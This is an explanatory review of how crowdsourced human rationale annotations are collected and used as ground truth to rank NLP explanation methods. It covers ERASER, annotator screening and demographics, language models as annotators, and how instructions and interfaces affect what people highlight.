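# Crowdsourced rationale annotations as ground truth for explanation methods

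## Human rationales and how they are used to score explanation methods

A language model that classifies texts outputs only a label. Explanation methods try to supply the reasons, most often by identifying the input words that mattered for the label. To find out which method works best, researchers in natural language processing commonly ask people to highlight the words that justify the correct label, then measure how much each method's words overlap with the highlighted ones. The highlighted words serve as "ground truth", the standard for judging whether a method is right. Many of them come from crowdsourcing websites, where people do small tasks for pay.

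Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, showed annotators a film review sentence labeled positive, shortened here to "one of the best films of the year … a psychological masterpiece". If an annotator who knows the label highlights *best* and *masterpiece*, those two words are her rationale. A rationale is the set of words or spans that an annotator or a method marks as evidence for a label. It becomes a reference rationale when researchers score a method against it, whether it comes from one annotator or combines several annotators' work.

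A model also classifies the sentence as positive, and a feature attribution method scores each word's importance to that output. In this example, the invented scores are 0.9 for *masterpiece*, 0.6 for *films*, 0.5 for *best*, and less for every other word. The annotator marked two words, so the researcher takes the method's top two, *masterpiece* and *films*, and finds one of them in the reference rationale. The researcher averages such comparisons over a few hundred sentences to rank the method against others. If the annotator had instead highlighted the phrases "one of the best films" and "a psychological masterpiece", both of the method's words would have been in the rationale, with no change in the model or the method.

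This comparison measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider good evidence. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Perhaps *films* was more frequent in the favourable reviews of the training data and the model came to depend on it. A method that ranks *films* high would then be describing the model correctly, even though the high score looks like a mistake. The annotator can't know whether this happened, because she never saw the model. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that plausibility and faithfulness do not necessarily correlate.

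### Five ways to score a word

Chiang and Lee compared five widely used attribution methods. All five start from a trained classifier, which turns each word into a vector of numbers (its embedding) and then computes a raw score (the logit) for each label.

Gradient scores a word by how steeply the logit of the correct label, *f*, changes with the word's embedding, *e*. The score is the length of the gradient vector, ‖∂*f*/∂*e*‖. Smooth Gradient averages this length over several copies of the sentence, each with a little random noise added to the embeddings, so the score depends less on the gradient at any one point. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at small steps from an input in which every embedding is zero to the real sentence, and uses the length of the sum as the score.

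The other two methods alter the sentence and measure the effect on the logit. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and records how far the logit of the correct label falls, with a larger fall giving the word a higher score. LIME deletes many random sets of words and records the logit for each altered version. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the logit from the words still present, and scores each word by the absolute size of its coefficient.

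All of these methods except Occlusion score words with lengths or absolute values, which are never negative, so a word that pulls the model away from the correct label can score as high as one that pulls towards it. Annotators mark only the words that support the label, so some of the disagreement between them and these methods comes from how the scores are computed.

### From training data to test data

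The film-review rationales used in many of these comparisons were first collected as training data. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train classifiers with fewer labelled examples. A positive review contains hundreds of words, and highlighting a few phrases narrows down which of them made it positive. One of the three annotated 1,800 of 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, marking an average of between eight and nine phrases in each.

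For every marked phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a weighted sum of features, and penalised it when it did not score the original above the copy by a set margin *μ*. For a positive review with features *x*, a copy with features *v* and weights *w*, this requires *w·x* − *w·v* ≥ *μ*. With the largest training set, accuracy on 200 held-back reviews rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent.

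Zaidan and colleagues collected the rationales for training, so their guidelines told annotators that they did not need to mark everything and could skim a plot summary, even if that meant missing a rationale here and there. The researchers suspected that such "lazy" annotators would be preferable, because the phrases people notice fastest might also be the most useful for learning, but they could not test this. An unmarked rationale does little harm in training, but when the marks are used to test explanations, a method that correctly picks out that phrase is scored as wrong.

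Accuracy fell significantly when the classifier was trained on reviews with the marked phrases removed, and fell further when it was trained on only the marked phrases. The marked phrases therefore held much of the usable evidence, but the classifier also used text that the annotator had not marked.

In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) explicitly treated annotators' highlights as noisy signals. Their statistical model of the annotator allowed for people who highlight a word only to avoid ending a highlight mid-phrase, and for people who leave out important words. They collected highlights from six more annotators on 100 reviews and found it useful to fit separate parameters to each person's style.

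Later researchers reused the reviews with changes. In *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) trained a neural network on them and counted the whole sentence around each marked snippet as the rationale. This suited their model, but the rationales then covered more text than the original snippets. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) also used the rationales for training, but then evaluated the quality of the model's explanations.

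*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) then used human rationales as the standard for scoring explanations. It is a benchmark, a fixed collection of data and scores that lets different groups compare results. It puts seven existing datasets, ranging in size from 2,000 film reviews to about 569,000 sentence pairs, into one format of text, label and human rationale. The lengths below are in tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the share marked refers to the training data.

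| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length | Share marked | Do the marks cover all the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial reports that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% | No; fuller marks for part of the validation and test data |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 6.6% | No; fuller marks for 199 test documents |
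| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | No; fuller marks for the test reviews |
| FEVER | Whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | More or less |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true | 303 | 17.4% | More or less |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | 26.6% | More or less |
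| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 27.3% | More or less |

The datasets differ in length and in what annotators marked. In most of them annotators marked whole sentences, but in the film reviews they marked phrases, and in e-SNLI they marked fewer than two words at a time on average. A method that picks out single words will score poorly against whole sentences, however well it chooses the words. Chiang and Lee also found gaps in the benchmark's documentation of its annotators.

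### Sufficient and comprehensive rationales

The last column of the table uses a distinction from DeYoung and colleagues. A human rationale is sufficient if the marked words are enough to support the label, and comprehensive if they include all the evidence for it. They wrote that the rationales in ERASER are generally sufficient but not necessarily comprehensive, though they considered four of the seven datasets more or less comprehensive as they stood. That seems generous for e-SNLI, because annotators had to highlight only one word when one sentence in a pair followed from the other.

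If a long film review praises the acting, the script, the music and the ending, an annotator can justify the label by marking only the praise for the acting and the script. A method that picks the praise for the music and the ending has found equally good evidence but scores zero, because the score depends on which of several good reasons the annotator happened to mark.

To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues paid for new, fuller rationales on parts of three datasets. In the film-review validation data, they found that 7.5 per cent of the text was marked under the original annotation, compared with 19.1 per cent in a set of 50 reviews with fuller marks. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give 7.2 per cent of words for the original rationales and 31.4 per cent for the fuller ones. Both comparisons concern the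 same collection of reviews, and the main change was that annotators were asked to mark everything. The film-review marks are still uneven. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) shows one ERASER review with a rationale made up of very short spans and another with a rationale that runs over a few sentences.

DeYoung and colleagues wrote that agreement with human rationales does "not establish whether the model actually relied on these particular rationales". They therefore added a test of faithfulness that needs no human annotations. It deletes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's probability for its answer drops. Confusingly, they called this score comprehensiveness, a term they also used for how thoroughly an annotator had marked the evidence.

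Their first results on film reviews show why both measures matter, since the best-scoring method depended on the measure used. They compared simple gradients, LIME and attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different words). On agreement with the human ranking of words, where higher is better, attention scored 0.417, gradients 0.385 and LIME 0.280, against 0.259 for random scores. On the deletion test the order was reversed, with LIME first at 0.187, then gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129. The reversal does not hold on every dataset; on FEVER, LIME led on both measures.

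### The practice today

Researchers still rank explanation methods by how well they match human rationales. Brinner and Zarrieß tested their new method on ERASER's film reviews, using the fuller rationales. It scored 0.473 on token F1, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine versions of established methods, including Occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients, scored between 0.425 and 0.436. These nine scores are so close that their order could plausibly change if different people had marked the reviews. On a stricter score for matching whole spans, the same nine ranged from 0.036 to 0.125, and Occlusion moved from the middle of the group to first.

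*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared a new method with thirteen baselines on hate speech, film-review sentences and grammatical errors. The method is a small neural network that learns from rationales, some human and some generated by a language model, how to turn attention patterns into importance scores. It had the best word overlap on all three tasks, scoring 0.473 on hate speech against 0.396 for the best baseline. For each task, Mihaila trained the network only on the other two, so it had not seen rationales for the task under test. But it had still learned to imitate the kind of annotation used to score it, which most of the baselines had not. The result is therefore good evidence that the network can predict what people highlight, but much weaker evidence about how the classifier works.

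Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, found that no method scored best on both of their collections of social media posts. On English posts, attention reached a word overlap of 0.58 with the human rationales and LIME 0.19. On posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME reached 0.45 and attention 0.21. Unusually, they trained a separate classifier for each method and penalised it when the method's scores departed from the human rationales, so the figures compare pairs of classifier and method. The human rationales served as both training signal and test.

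The classifiers in all three papers are BERT-base, a language model from 2018, or close relatives of it. They are far smaller than the language models now in general use.

### From annotator to ranking

Between the first annotator and the final ranking lie eight steps, and a different choice at any of them can change the result.

1. Researchers recruit annotators, who may be crowd workers, students, specialists or the researchers themselves.
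2. They write the instructions, choose any examples, build the interface and decide whether annotators see the correct label. Together with recruitment, these choices make up the protocol.
3. The annotators mark the texts, and different people often mark different words in the same text.
4. Researchers combine the marks into a reference rationale. Qureshi and colleagues keep every word that any annotator marked; a majority vote would keep fewer.
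5. They choose a model and the texts on which to explain it. Mihaila uses only texts that the model classifies correctly.
6. The attribution method scores the input. Models such as BERT split rare words into pieces, so researchers also need a rule for turning the scores of the pieces into one score per word. Chiang and Lee take the highest.
7. A cut-off turns the scores into yes/no marks. Often this is top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring words. Mihaila sets k to the average length of the human rationales, which gives 3 words for film-review sentences and 15 for grammatical errors.
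8. A formula measures the match between the method's marks or scores and the reference rationale, and the results over all texts put the methods in order.

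## Who does the annotating

Researchers who recruit through a crowdsourcing website know little about the people who supply the rationales. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, anyone with internet access and an Amazon account can take on tasks. Researchers can filter workers by approval rate (the percentage of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted), assuming that careful workers have higher rates.

### Screening by approval rate

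Chiang and Lee tested this assumption on 100 common-sense questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short film-review extracts. They chose only items with a correct and unambiguous label. Workers saw the text and the correct answer, then marked each word 1 if it supported the answer or 0 if it did not. Three workers annotated each item, at eight US cents apiece. Chiang and Lee recruited workers at three levels, with approval rates above 80, 90 and 95 per cent, and warned all workers that answers with no words marked would be rejected.

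With the cutoff at 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the CoS-E annotations still came back empty, compared with about 1.7 per cent at a cutoff of 95 per cent. Chiang and Lee give the first figure as a share of annotations and the second as a share of annotators, so the two are not strictly comparable. The difference in wording may be a slip, since five empty answers out of 300 (three for each of 100 questions) would also be 1.7 per cent.

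Working time was a less reliable signal. Chiang and Lee expected an item to take about 40 seconds. On CoS-E the average rose with the approval threshold, from 22 to 30 to 52 seconds, but on SST-2 the workers with the lowest threshold took longest, averaging 71 seconds against 27 and 30 for the other two groups. Times within that slowest group varied widely, with about a third of workers spending less than 30 seconds on an item and about a third more than 90. Chiang and Lee doubted that anyone could annotate an item decently in under 30 seconds. By that standard, the better-qualified groups look no more reliable on SST-2, because they averaged 30 seconds or less.

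The researchers then read the annotations that were not empty and found obviously bad ones at all three levels. Some workers had marked only the first words of the text, often a word like *the* or *is*. Others had missed clearly important words, or had marked words apparently at random, most of them function words and punctuation. Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification, which is awarded for a long record of success across many clients, also consistently produced poor annotations.

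Chiang and Lee judged these annotations by eye and did not count them, so their experiment shows that bad work gets through every filter but not how much. One likely reason it gets through is that an approval rate only records whether earlier clients accepted the work. Clients can reject empty answers automatically, but they have to read the text to notice careless ones.

For their later experiments on instructions, Chiang and Lee therefore picked workers by hand. They posted ten similar tasks, open to workers with an approval rate above 95 per cent and more than 5,000 accepted tasks, and kept those who spent a reasonable time on each item and consistently gave valid answers. They tried not to favour any one pattern of marking. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it means the researchers' own idea of a valid rationale partly determined who supplied the ground truth. The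 results also come from better workers than most requesters would get with an approval filter alone.

### What ERASER discloses about its annotators

Anyone who scores a method on a benchmark relies on someone else's screening of the annotators. Chiang and Lee looked up what researchers had disclosed about the annotators of ERASER's seven datasets.

| Dataset | Where the annotators came from | Their qualifications | Pay disclosed? | Detailed instructions disclosed? |
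|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Upwork | Two fluent English speakers | Yes | No |
| Evidence Inference | Upwork | Four medical professionals, fluent in English, who passed a trial task | Yes | No |
| BoolQ | Mechanical Turk | Approval rate above 98%, more than 10,000 accepted tasks, living in one of five English-speaking countries | Yes | No |
| CoS-E | Mechanical Turk | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
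| e-SNLI | Mechanical Turk | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
| MultiRC | Mechanical Turk | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
| FEVER | Unclear | Not disclosed | No | Yes |

By this count, none of the seven datasets has a full description of both the annotators and their instructions. The entries for Movie Reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ cover only the fuller rationales that DeYoung and colleagues commissioned for ERASER. For the other four, Chiang and Lee relied on the papers that introduced the datasets.

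DeYoung and colleagues hired two freelancers through Upwork to annotate film reviews for $8.50 an hour. Each first annotated six reviews, which the researchers compared with their own annotations. The medical professionals cost $13 per article, which took 31 minutes on average, or about $25 an hour. The BoolQ workers earned $1.50 per document, which took 21 minutes on average, or about $4.30 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues wrote that they had not expected the task to take so long and had not intended to pay so little. A flat fee per document also rewards skimming, which is a problem when the task is to find every piece of evidence in up to 1,500 tokens.

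One of the dataset's creators marked the rationales in most of the original film reviews. A method trained on those rationales may do badly on the freelancers' test rationales because it learned one person's habits.

### Age and ethnicity

Careful annotators may still differ in what they consider good evidence. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) examined whether these differences are related to age and ethnicity, and whether models match some groups better than others. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and formed six groups by crossing three ethnic categories with two age bands, under 36 and over 37.

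The texts were 480 customer-review sentences from DynaSent, 263 sentences from SST-2 and 500 questions from CoS-E. Each annotator handled about ten items, and each item went to one person from every group. Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose the label themselves, whereas most people who collect rationales supply it. They reasoned that people are bad at explaining other people's choices, and that a supplied label might fit some groups' intuitions better than others'.

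They kept 744 of the 929 people they recruited. The table adds up their figures for each group across the three datasets and gives the average share of each text that the group marked.

| Group | Recruited | Kept | Marked in DynaSent | Marked in SST-2 | Marked in CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 131 | 124 | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, younger | 139 | 124 | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
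| Latino, older | 188 | 124 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, younger | 201 | 124 | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, older | 135 | 124 | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| White, younger | 135 | 124 | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

Jakobsen and colleagues excluded 185 people, 141 of them from the two Latino groups. A few failed an attention check or gave an age that did not match their Prolific profile, but the main reason was that many people whom Prolific listed as Latino or Hispanic described themselves as White in the researchers' own survey. The researchers stress that these answers are not necessarily mistakes, since people often identify with more than one ethnicity, but they replaced these participants to keep the groups distinct. As a result, the Latino groups in the analysis leave out many people who would count as Latino in everyday life.

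The researchers compared rationales only where all six annotators had chosen the same label, which left 522 of the 1,243 items. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to other people's, and those of younger Black annotators were the least similar, especially on the two sentiment datasets. But no item in the analysis has two annotators from the same group, so we don't know how much two younger Black annotators differ from each other. This makes it hard to tell how much of their difference from everyone else comes from the group and how much from the particular people who took part.

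Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 BERT-type language models on each task and explained their outputs with two attribution methods. Attention Rollout combines a model's attention weights across all its layers. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to give each input word a share. With LRP, the average word overlap with human rationales (token F1) was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. On IoU F1, a stricter score that counts a text only if the overlap passes a threshold, the average was 0.24 and the gap was 0.081.

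"Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?" concludes that models' rationales match those of older and white annotators best. On the sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except for white annotators on SST-2. On CoS-E, there were no large differences between groups. The gaps between groups were no smaller for larger models.

The age result may partly reflect how much text each group marked. If an annotator and a method each pick 30 per cent of the words at random, about 30 per cent of the words each picks will also be picked by the other, so token F1 will be about 0.30. If they each pick 35 per cent, it will be about 0.35. Jakobsen and colleagues had the method select the same share of words as the group marked on average, so a group that marks more text gets a higher score by chance alone.

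In the table, older annotators marked more than younger ones in five of the six comparisons on sentiment data. The exception is white annotators on SST-2, as it was in the match with models. The groups' averages differ by up to 5.6 percentage points on DynaSent and 7.6 on SST-2, but by only 2.2 on CoS-E, where the models showed no large preference. These differences are large enough to account for much of a gap of 0.054. They explain less of the better match with white annotators, because Black annotators marked slightly more of DynaSent than white annotators did.

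The average score of 0.29 is close to what random selection would give, so these models and methods agreed little with any group. Repeating the study with a chance-corrected score and several annotators from each group per text would make the result much easier to interpret.

A gap of 0.054 could matter in practice, because it is larger than the differences in word overlap between the established methods that Brinner and Zarrieß compared. However, if a change of annotators raises or lowers every method's score equally, the ranking stays the same. Jakobsen and colleagues saw similar group patterns with both of their attribution methods, which is mildly reassuring, but they did not test whether the better method depends on the group.

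### Crowd workers, students and experts

Researchers who distrust crowd workers can hire people with relevant training. Studies that use trained annotators usually also use different texts or instructions from crowdsourced studies, so it is hard to tell whether trained annotators produce better rationales.

The cleanest comparisons of crowd workers and experts come from related tasks that both groups did. In *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), both highlighted descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes in medical abstracts, and the crowd's combined highlights compared well with the experts'. In *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (2019), both marked the parts of sentences that argue for or against a position. With five workers per sentence, agreement between crowd and experts reached 0.71 on Krippendorff's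 alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Crowds did much worse with poetry. In *PO-EMO* (2020), annotators named the emotions that stanzas of poems aroused in them. Experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.70 (a similar measure for pairs of annotators), but ten crowd workers agreed with them at only 0.24. That agreement rose steadily with the number of workers, so more than ten might have narrowed the gap.

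The nature of the task probably explains much of the contrast. A medical abstract describes the patients explicitly, whereas a reader has to interpret a poem to name its emotion. Marking the reasons for a label can resemble either task. Someone who understands the terminology can easily find the sentence in a trial report that gives the result, but which words make a film review positive is partly a matter of taste.

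Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used film-review rationales from both crowd workers and trained annotators. They asked four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify each sentence and then list the words that supported the answer. On English sentences, the kappa between the models' lists and the human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for both groups of annotators.

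This comparison could easily hide an effect of training, because the two sets of rationales differ in almost everything else. The crowd rationales are from Jakobsen and colleagues, who had about eight annotators per sentence and let them choose their own labels. The trained annotators were two native speakers with a background in linguistics, who worked on a different selection of sentences and saw the correct label.

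Brandl and Eberle also collected rationales for about 100 climate change claims. Annotators read each claim alongside five statements from Wikipedia and marked the words that supported or contradicted it. The researchers first tried to recruit annotators on Prolific, but people struggled to open the annotation software through the correct link and to understand all the parts of the task. After several attempts, they gave up on crowdsourcing and used three annotators whom they instructed personally, two students and one of the researchers.

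Even so, the three annotators agreed at an average kappa of only 0.36. Brandl and Eberle attribute this to the material. One claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, without specifying where or since when. Even with personal instruction, annotators had to decide for themselves whether a statement about one period or region counted as evidence.

This casts some doubt on a decision by DeYoung and colleagues, who had only one professional annotate each of 125 medical articles because they thought people with so much expertise would probably agree. They may be right, since a doctor knows which numbers in a trial report matter, but there is no way to check with one annotator per article.

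### Language models as annotators

Language models can now produce rationales far more cheaply than people can. Mihaila needed rationales for SST-2 and for CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. He first had four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, highlight words in HateXplain, a set of hateful and offensive posts that already had human rationales. The highlights from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human ones most closely.

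Mihaila then prepared 30 human-annotated examples for each of the two new datasets, tried seven versions of the prompt, and had Claude annotate about 6,000 training sentences from SST-2 and 2,426 from CoLA. He kept a rationale only if Claude had also given the correct label.

Claude's marks matched human ones well on grammar (CoLA) and less well on sentiment (SST-2). On CoLA, 85 per cent of the words Claude marked were also in the human rationales, and it marked 92 per cent of the words people had marked. On SST-2, the figures were 58 and 77 per cent.

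The rationales for the test data matter more, and Mihaila's account of them is inconsistent. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the test sentences, with an alpha of 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. The appendix gives the same two values but describes two people independently verifying a subset of rationales that Claude had written, covering 195 of the 436 test sentences in SST-2 and 51 of the 161 in CoLA.

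It matters which account is correct, because annotators can agree more when they check a model's choices than when they work alone. Suppose Anna and Ben each mark three words in a 20-word sentence, working alone, and agree on only one. Their kappa is 0.22. Now suppose a model has already marked three words and they only have to check them. All three seem reasonable, so Anna changes nothing and Ben removes one. Their kappa is now 0.77, although neither has changed their mind about which words matter most.

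Agreement between independent annotators is evidence that the text led them to the same words. Verifiers start from the same model suggestions, so they can agree simply by leaving those suggestions unchanged. They are also likely to miss the same words, since noticing a missing word takes more effort than approving the words already marked. A high agreement score then mainly indicates that the model's suggestions were acceptable, which is a much weaker claim than that people would have chosen those words on their own.

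Mihaila attributes the 0.84 on SST-2 to clear sentiment words such as *excellent* and *terrible*. That is possible, but verification would explain such an unusually high figure at least as well. Chiang and Lee, who considered sentiment more subjective than common sense, found that hand-picked workers often disagreed on SST-2 sentences. On HateXplain, where three people annotated every post, alpha is 0.46.

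Model-written references may also make an evaluation circular. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same annotation procedure and agreement values, so it is a second use of this approach rather than independent support for it. Its explanation method uses a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rewrite parts of a sentence, and then measures how the classifier's output changes. If Claude also wrote the first draft of the reference rationales, a method built on Claude might have an advantage.

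They also ran the method with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Claude, which allows a rough check for bias. Their main score measures how well a method ranks the human-marked words above the rest. On HateXplain, whose rationales are entirely human, Gemini scored 0.66 and Claude 0.63. Both scored 0.68 on SST-2, and on CoLA Claude scored 0.60 and Gemini 0.54. Claude did relatively better on the two datasets where it may have drafted the reference annotations. But with only 50 test sentences per dataset, differences of this size could easily be chance, so they justify a closer look but aren't evidence of bias.

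How well a model can stand in for human annotators also depends on the task. In Brandl and Eberle's study, people agreed with one another on rationales for climate claims at a kappa of 0.36. The best of the four models agreed with the human rationales at 0.24, and the other three at between 0.12 and 0.18. These were small models explaining their own answers. A larger model given human rationales to imitate, as in Mihaila's procedure, might do considerably better.

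Researchers may also receive model-written rationales without asking for them, because a crowd worker can paste the text into a chatbot and copy its answer. None of the rationale studies above measured how often this happens. Chiang and Lee collected their annotations before ChatGPT was released, when a careless worker was likely to leave the answer empty or mark a few function words. A worker who copies from a chatbot could pass every filter Chiang and Lee used by submitting sensible words after a plausible delay. If several workers used the same chatbot, their rationales would also agree unusually well.

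## What annotators are asked to mark, and with what interface

Careful annotators can interpret the same request differently. When a researcher asks for the important words in a hostile film review, one person may mark *worst*, another *worst movie* and a third *the worst movie I have seen*. All three have found the same evidence but marked different amounts of text.

Two experiments published in 2022 tested how instructions and interfaces affect what annotators mark, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues concluded that the interface matters more than the wording of the instructions. Chiang and Lee concluded that different instructions lead to quite different annotations.

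### Six wordings of one request

Sullivan and colleagues recruited 332 people through Prolific in August and September 2021. Everyone saw the same ten film reviews, totaling 2,254 words. Two of the reviews were highly positive, two highly negative, two long and two short, and the last two mostly described the film without clearly judging it.

For each review, participants first chose a label, positive or negative. On the next screen they marked the words that supported it, usually by clicking single words or dragging across several. Before starting, they completed a tutorial with animated examples and answered two quiz questions. The experiment had three phases with different people in each. The researchers assigned participants to conditions at random and reported results for 18 people per condition.

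The first phase, with 119 participants, compared six wordings.

| Wording | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The most important words and phrases that suggest the review is positive (or negative) |
| Generalising | The same, but only words and phrases that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews |
| Target | The same as neutral, aiming for 10 to 20 per cent of the words |
| Target with counter | The same target, with a running percentage on the screen |
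| Recommendation | The most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film (or not to) |
| Everything | ALL words and phrases that would suggest the review is positive (or negative) |

The recommendation wording comes from Zaidan and colleagues' original film-review project, and Sen and colleagues used the "everything" wording in 2020.

The wording had little effect on how much people marked. The median participant marked between 8.7 and 13.4 per cent of the words, depending on the wording, and these differences were not statistically significant. Individuals differed much more. Under the recommendation wording, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8 per cent of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2 per cent.

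With groups of 18, a non-significant result is weak evidence on its own, because the standard deviation within each group was between 4.1 and 6.9 percentage points and an experiment of this size would often miss a true difference of three or four points. However, Sullivan and colleagues used the recommendation wording again in the third phase, and the median was 14.2 per cent, higher than for any of the six wordings in the first phase. If the median can change that much when new people get the same instruction, the differences between the six wordings may be due to chance.

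People also marked much the same words under each wording. The researchers counted how many of the 18 participants in each group had marked each word, then correlated the counts for every pair of wordings. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95. When the researchers drew only three people at random from each group, the correlations, averaged over 1,000 draws, fell to between 0.56 and 0.65, because individual habits no longer average out with so few people.

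The two target wordings were a weak test of whether people follow a quota, because the targets were close to the amount people marked anyway. A target of 5 or 30 per cent would have been more informative.

### Clicking and dragging

In the third phase, Sullivan and colleagues kept the recommendation wording and changed the interface. Some participants could drag across a phrase, as before, while others had to click every word separately. Some of the second group were also asked only for "words" instead of "words and phrases". The table gives the results, with counts out of 18 people for one short negative review.

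| | Dragging, "words and phrases" | Clicking only, "words and phrases" | Clicking only, "words" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of words marked | 14.2% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Marked *worst* | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Marked all of *worst movie I have seen* | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Marked *bad* in *so bad* | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Marked *so* in *so bad* | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Marked *destroyed* | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Correlation with dragging, 18 people per group | – | 0.84 | 0.76 |
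| Correlation with dragging, 3 people per group | – | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Almost everyone marked *worst* and *bad* with either interface, but the amount of surrounding text they included differed. Half of the people who could drag marked the whole of *worst movie I have seen*, while most of those who had to click left out *I have seen*.

People who had to click marked *destroyed* more often than people who could drag, although they marked much less overall. The review ends by saying that the film would be worth watching only if every other film on earth had been destroyed. People who could drag tended to mark a long stretch of this sentence or none of it. Those who had to click often marked only the last word, apparently to stand for the whole thought. A researcher therefore can't turn dragged rationales into clicked ones just by trimming words.

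Clicking also shifted the marks towards adjectives. Adjectives made up 17.1 per cent of the marked words when people dragged, and 37.4 per cent when they had to click and the instructions asked only for "words". This was mainly because people marked far fewer words of other kinds. The share of all adjectives that people marked fell from 31.3 to 22.0 per cent, while the shares for other parts of speech fell from 10.3–25.1 per cent to 0.6–6.7 per cent. Sullivan and colleagues point out that adjectives carry much of the sentiment in a review, so the shift might be different in another task.

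The researchers had expected clicking to make people more careful. It may have, but people who had to click also finished significantly faster. Effort is a simpler explanation. Marking *worst movie I have seen* takes one drag or five clicks, so people who have to click may leave out words that don't seem worth a click. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Asking for "words" had a smaller effect of its own. Among people who had to click, 71.0 per cent of selections were one word long when the instructions asked for "words", compared with 46.8 per cent when they asked for "words and phrases". No group that could drag was asked for "words" alone, so we don't know how much that instruction would shorten selections when people can drag.

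### Vague requests, examples and a removal test

Chiang and Lee kept the interface fixed and changed the instructions. They reused the SST-2 sentences and CoS-E questions from their screening experiment and again supplied the correct answer, but this time they used hand-picked workers. The workers entered a 0 or 1 for each word and could not drag across a phrase to select it. Three workers annotated each text under each of seven instructions.

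| Instruction | What workers had to mark |
|---|---|
| Word, support | Each word that supports the label |
| Word, critical | Each word that is critical for predicting the label |
| Part, support | The parts of the text that support the label |
| Part, critical | The parts of the text that are critical for predicting the label |
| Short examples | As "part, support", with four examples that mark only the most telling words |
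| Long examples | As "part, support", with four examples that mark complete phrases |
| Removal test | Each word whose removal would lower the worker's confidence in the label |

The first four are vague because none of them explains what it means for a word to support a label or be critical for predicting it. The removal test is an operational definition. It replaces a vague word such as "important" with a test the annotator can apply to each word by imagining the text without it.

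Chiang and Lee measured the average annotation length and the average share of stop words, which are common words such as *the* and *is*. For *N* annotations, the two measures are

length = (1/*N*) Σ (*i*ⱼ / *l*ⱼ)

stop-word share = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*ⱼ / *i*ⱼ)

where *l*ⱼ is the number of words in text *j*, *i*ⱼ is the number that the worker marked, and *s*ⱼ is the number of marked words that are stop words. If a worker marks five words in a 20-word sentence and one of them is *the*, the length is 25 per cent and the stop-word share is 20 per cent.

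With the "word, support" instruction, workers marked 36 per cent of the words on SST-2 and 32 per cent on CoS-E. Stop words made up 21 and 17 per cent of the marked words, respectively. The other vague instructions showed no meaningful pattern, and asking for "parts" did not produce longer annotations than asking for "words". Chiang and Lee suggest that workers took the two terms to mean the same thing. A similar change did shorten the selections in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because each condition had its own tutorial, which could show people what the request meant.

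The removal test gave the shortest annotations and the fewest stop words on both datasets. On CoS-E, workers marked only about 20 per cent of the words. As intended, workers who saw the long examples marked significantly more text, and more stop words, than those who saw the short ones.

These shares are much higher than in the experiment with full reviews, mainly because the texts are so short. According to Brandl and Eberle, the SST-2 sentences in Jakobsen and colleagues' collection average 18 tokens, so 36 per cent of an average sentence is six or seven words. The ten reviews in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment average 225 words, so even the lowest median, 4.5 per cent, is about ten words per review.

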